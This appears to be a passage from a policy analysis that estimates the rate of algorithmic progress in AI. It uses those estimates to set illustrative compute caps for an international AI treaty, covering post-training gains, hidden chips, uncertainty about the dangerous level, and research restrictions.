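The usual estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a scaling law to results from more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, allowing a given amount of data and a given model size to become more effective over time. It found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. This is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, and it includes only improvements in pretraining.

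In December 2025 Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of a developer's methods and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta had trained several sizes in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so each year the compute needed for a fixed level of ability fell by a factor of

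exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on k. One Llama generation implies a rate of 4, another implies a rate of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures, using a simpler method. It finds the least compute any developer had used to reach each of a series of scores on a general index of ability, and tracks how that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate of decline across the scores was 16× per year, and a weighted average was about 60×. After considering other evidence, the paper settles on 20× per year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

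A critic of the LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that most of the result came from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which later developers could easily beat. The critic withdrew that claim after the author removed both models and got 44× and 16× per year. But the critic's broader complaint is hard to answer. Individual scores gave rates from about 2× to about 30,000× per year, so the average depends a lot on how one weights them.

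Both also forecast how much compute it would take to match the score of DeepSeek's model V3.2-Exp, which was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The author predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would match it with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentyfold reduction, and the critic predicted about 3 × 10²³, a thirteenfold reduction. They therefore disagreed much more about the method than about the likely outcome. The critic did expect such comparisons to overstate real progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests.

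Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these studies and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates and gets only about 2.5-fold a year, but the main estimate measures how fast the compute needed to run a model is falling, which is a different quantity.

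### Why the estimates differ

The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. The threefold estimate stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. MIRI's period includes the arrival of reasoning models, which improved sharply for little extra training compute. MIRI also scored these models at their highest effort setting, so some of the apparent saving in training compute comes from using more compute when the model answers.

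MIRI also measures how quickly developers catch up with a level others have already reached. A follower can use much less training compute by distilling an existing model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the original training compute. Ho and Denain's team excluded distilled models because they wanted to know how ability depends on a model's own training compute.

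The right rate depends on whether any model has already reached the dangerous level. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets a developer reproduce an existing ability with less compute but doesn't carry the developer past the best teacher. If D lies above every existing model, the catch-up rate is too fast, because a violator has no model at that level to copy. If a model at D exists and people can still use it, the catch-up rate applies. A low cap that leaves the strongest models running therefore has to allow for A growing faster below those models' level than above it.

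### Caps for one dangerous level

Suppose that D is 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed this level, so the example assumes that a few of today's models are already dangerous in some respect. That is pessimistic if the danger is superintelligence. Suppose also that G is 20, the top of the range that Heim and Koessler cite, and that the cap stays in place for 18 months.

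If methods improve r times a year, A after 18 months is r to the power 1.5. At threefold a year, that is 5.2, and

P < 10²⁶ / (20 × 5.2) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

This happens to be MIRI's cap, but the drafters did not derive it this way, and if D were 10²⁷, the same calculation would give a cap of 10²⁵. The table repeats the calculation for the other rates. Its last column, which doesn't depend on D or G, shows how long better methods take to use up a tenfold margin.

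| Yearly improvement in methods | A after 18 months | Illustrative cap with G = 20 | Illustrative cap without G | Life of a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times, pretraining only | 5.2 | 9.6 × 10²³ | Not applicable | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 14.7 | 3.4 × 10²³ | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 10 times | 32 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| 16 times | 64 | 7.8 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 10 months |
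| 60 times | 465 | 1.1 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²³ | 7 months |

With G included, the faster rates lead to extremely low caps. At a rate of 60× per year, the cap falls to about 10²² FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval.

These low figures include some gains twice. The rate of 16 is high partly because reasoning training arrived between 2023 and 2025, and reasoning training is also the main reason to set G as high as 20. Using both numbers counts the same invention as a gain a violator can get today and as one that will keep recurring. Without G, a rate of 16 gives a cap of about 1.6 × 10²⁴, slightly higher than the cap from the threefold rate with G, and a rate of 60 gives a cap of about 2 × 10²³.

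Dropping G altogether would go too far, though. Epoch AI notes that the faster estimates include only some of the gains from post-training, since developers publish little about how much compute they spend on it. A violator would also train for dangerous skills that a general index barely measures. If the violator could add a factor of two that the rate misses, the cap would be about 8 × 10²³ at a rate of 16 times a year and about 10²³ at 60 times a year.

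The choice also depends on whether D refers to released models or base models. A small G is reasonable for released models, but for base models G has to stay in the sum at its full value, and the rate should cover only what people invent afterwards.

Multiplying the gains may overstate them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested improvements to language models separately and then together. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9. They studied pretraining, so their result doesn't show how G and A interact. If G and A also combine to less than their product, the caps in the table are somewhat lower than they need to be, which is the safer error.

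The same calculation applies to existing models, which the cap does not cover. With G at 20 and no improvement in methods, any model trained with more than 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the training compute of gpt-oss-120B, could reach the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP on the day the treaty took effect. If a violator could only double the effective compute the developer had achieved, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and most existing models would fall below it.

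### How long a margin lasts

A margin of M that has to cover only better methods lasts

t = ln M / ln r years

If G takes up part of the margin at the start, the margin lasts ln(M / G) / ln r years. If the margin is a hundredfold and G is 20, only a factor of five is left for better methods. That would last about 18 months at threefold a year, or seven months at 16 times a year, though the faster rate would count some of G twice.

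These lifetimes are short compared with the time officials take to make decisions. The European Commission left its compute threshold unchanged for more than two years. If a treaty body took as long, gains of threefold a year would use up a tenfold margin, and any of the faster rates would use it up well before the decision.

The rate may not be constant. Tadepalli modelled what happens if AI systems do a growing share of AI research while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations. He warns that 49% is not the probability of this happening, because he chose his input ranges to span the published estimates. But if it did happen, every lifetime in the table would be too long.

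A cap might also slow progress in methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which new methods help only if developers have enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, capability would eventually stop growing if compute did.

The main evidence for this comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who switched individual improvements on and off in small models. Earlier work had estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but these experiments could account for less than a tenfold gain. Extrapolating from them, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the rest to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The transformer was about 8 times more efficient than the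 LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher one, which takes more compute to reach.

If future improvements behave the same way, developers who stay below a cap will gain less from them than the historical rates suggest. A negotiator should consider this but not rely on it, because the experiments used no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a million times less than MIRI's cap. Epoch AI observes that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from better data. Better data may help just as much below a cap.

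### Hidden chips

The calculations so far assume that the violator trains openly at the cap and cheats afterwards. A state with enough hidden chips could instead ignore the cap. One H100 at full speed can do about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP a year. Real training runs achieve much less, so the table also gives figures for 30% of full speed.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP a year at full use | FLOP a year at 30% use | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP at full use |
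|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²³ | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 12 days |
| 500,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 days |

For this violator, P is whatever the hidden chips can compute. A cluster of 100,000 chips does 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, and with G × A at 100 the result is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 3,000 times the assumed dangerous level. Lowering the legal cap from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP does not change that figure. Only finding the chips protects against a large hidden cluster, because no margin on the cap limits what it can compute.

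We can still use the inequality to estimate how many hidden chips a treaty could tolerate. If D is 10²⁶, G is 20 and methods improve threefold a year, a violator needs about 10²⁴ FLOP. About 20 chips could supply that in 18 months at full use, or about 70 at 30% use. The tolerable number rises in proportion to D, so at full use it would be about 200 chips for 10²⁷ and 20,000 for 10²⁹. The AI Futures Project's scenario of a cheating China has 500,000 hidden chips, which exceeds all of these limits.

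These numbers are somewhat cautious, because the violator would have the full benefit of better methods only at the end of the period. But Scher and colleagues note that if methods improve threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor also shrinks threefold a year. At that rate, their limit of 16 unmonitored chips would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. *The Closing Window* argues that compute limits would probably become unworkable once someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on one consumer graphics card.

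### When nobody knows the dangerous level

A single guess at D hides the largest uncertainty. Suppose instead that D could be anywhere from 10²⁵ to 10²⁹ FLOP, with an equal chance of falling in each tenfold band. That gives a 25% chance that it lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, another 25% for the next band, and so on. Keep G × A at 100, roughly the product of 20 and 5.2 used above. The chance that a violator could reach the dangerous level is then

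(log₁₀(P × G × A) − 25) / 4

| Cap in FLOP | Violator's best model, in equivalent FLOP | Chance that this is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ | 75% |
| 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 50% |
| 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 25% |
| 10²³ | 10²⁵ | 0% |

These are the chances that a successful violator would end up with a dangerous model. The chance of a catastrophe is lower, because someone would have to cheat, escape detection, and then do harm with the model or lose control of it.

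The last row shows 0% only because the calculation assumes that D can't be below 10²⁵ and that G × A is exactly 100. Suppose a negotiator instead gives equal weight to three cases: threefold progress with G at 20, 16-fold progress with G left out, and 60-fold progress with G left out. The chance of danger is then about 6% at a cap of 10²³ and about 29% at 10²⁴. If G × A were 1,000, each cap in the table would have the risk now shown for the next higher cap, so the risk at 10²³ would be 25%.

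Evidence from existing models could also move the range up. The largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone who is sure that the resulting model was not dangerous would spread D from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁹. A cap of 10²⁵ would then carry a 13% chance of danger, and a cap of 10²⁴ would carry none. For that person, lowering the cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ would add fairly little safety.

### When a lower cap is worth its cost

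In the simple table, each tenfold cut from 10²⁵ to 10²³ lowers the chance of danger by 25 percentage points. Let v be the chance that someone cheats successfully and that a dangerous model, if they get one, leads to catastrophe. Let L be the loss from that catastrophe and C the cost of the cut, in the same units. The cut is worth making if

C < 0.25 × v × L

Counting lives gives a rough sense of scale. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and v is 1%, each cut prevents 20 million expected deaths. If the forgone models would have prevented 1% of the world's deaths, the figure used earlier for the harm from delay, the cut leads to 600,000 additional deaths a year. The cut would be worthwhile if it lasted less than about 33 years. If v is 0.1%, the limit is a little over three years, and if v is 0.01%, it is four months.

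This example probably overstates the harm from a single cut. The 1% figure was a guess about AI powerful enough to transform medicine, and even a cap of 10²⁵ might not allow such AI. Some of the people better medicine would have saved might also not be among those a catastrophe would kill, and some readers will want to count future generations, which makes L far larger. So the calculation is most useful for finding the value of v at which someone would change their mind.

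Existing models change the benefit of a lower cap much more. Suppose a violator can download a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and improve it by a factor of 20. Later pretraining methods don't help with an existing model, so its equivalent compute is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and it has a 33% chance of being dangerous whatever the cap is. Cutting the cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP now lowers the chance of a dangerous model from 50% to 33%, a reduction of 17 percentage points instead of 25, and cutting it further to 10²³ doesn't reduce the chance any more.

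That second cut would also burden universities and small companies, which can carry out training runs just above 10²³ FLOP. On these numbers, a cap of 10²⁴ is easier to defend than one of 10²³, unless the treaty can also keep strong existing models away from violators. The second cut would be more valuable if G is small for existing models, because the downloaded model would then be a weaker starting point.

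### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and shows how far the permitted cap moves.

| Input | Range | Change in the illustrative cap |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous level, D | 10²⁵ to 10²⁹ FLOP | 10,000-fold |
| Post-training gain, G | 1 to 100 | 100-fold |
| Rate of progress over 18 months | 3 to 60 times a year | 89-fold |
| Time before the cap changes, at 3 times a year | 18 months to 5 years | 47-fold |

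D matters most and is the hardest input to measure. Testing can narrow the range for G on a particular model. The 89-fold effect of the rate is overstated, because it combines real disagreement about progress with double counting of post-training gains. With G left out at the faster rates, the caps for rates of 3, 16 and 60 times a year differ by at most about sevenfold.

The rate matters more the longer a cap stands. Over five years, the difference between 3 and 16 times a year compounds to more than 4,000-fold, nearly as large as the whole range for D. A long agreement would therefore gain a lot from a better estimate of the rate. Tadepalli similarly found that knowing the rate at which AI becomes more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself, compared with 24% for his other five inputs combined.

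### What research restrictions would change

Restricting research into training methods would slow the growth of A, so the parties could set a higher cap for the same risk or keep the same cap for longer. The table assumes the threefold rate, with D at 10²⁶ and G at 20. Its pace scale is logarithmic, so half the pace means tripling every two years.

| Pace of progress under the treaty | Illustrative cap for 18 months | Illustrative cap for 5 years | Life of a tenfold margin |
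|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9.6 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²² | 2.1 years |
| Half | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| A quarter | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.4 years |
| No progress | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ | No limit |

For an 18-month agreement, even a perfect ban on research raises the cap only about fivefold. A better measurement of G might raise it as much and be far less intrusive. For a five-year agreement, the same ban raises the cap by a factor of 243, and without the ban the cap would have to start near the level at which MIRI begins monitoring. *The Closing Window* similarly concludes that governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

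Nobody knows how much restrictions would slow progress. Few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview most of them regularly. But researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments that won't open their military data centres may not open secret research programmes either. AI systems that could do the research themselves would make rules aimed at people much less effective.

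Limits on chips would help somewhat. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that a review of past advances found the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A covert team with few chips would struggle to repeat them, although it could still work on smaller ideas that take little compute to test.

Restrictions on algorithms alone could miss much of A. Epoch AI thinks a large part of recent progress came from better data, including text written by other models and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on this data, and outside contractors do much of the work. To halve the pace of A, a treaty would probably have to restrict the preparation of training data too, and inspectors would have to distinguish that work from ordinary data collection and cleaning.
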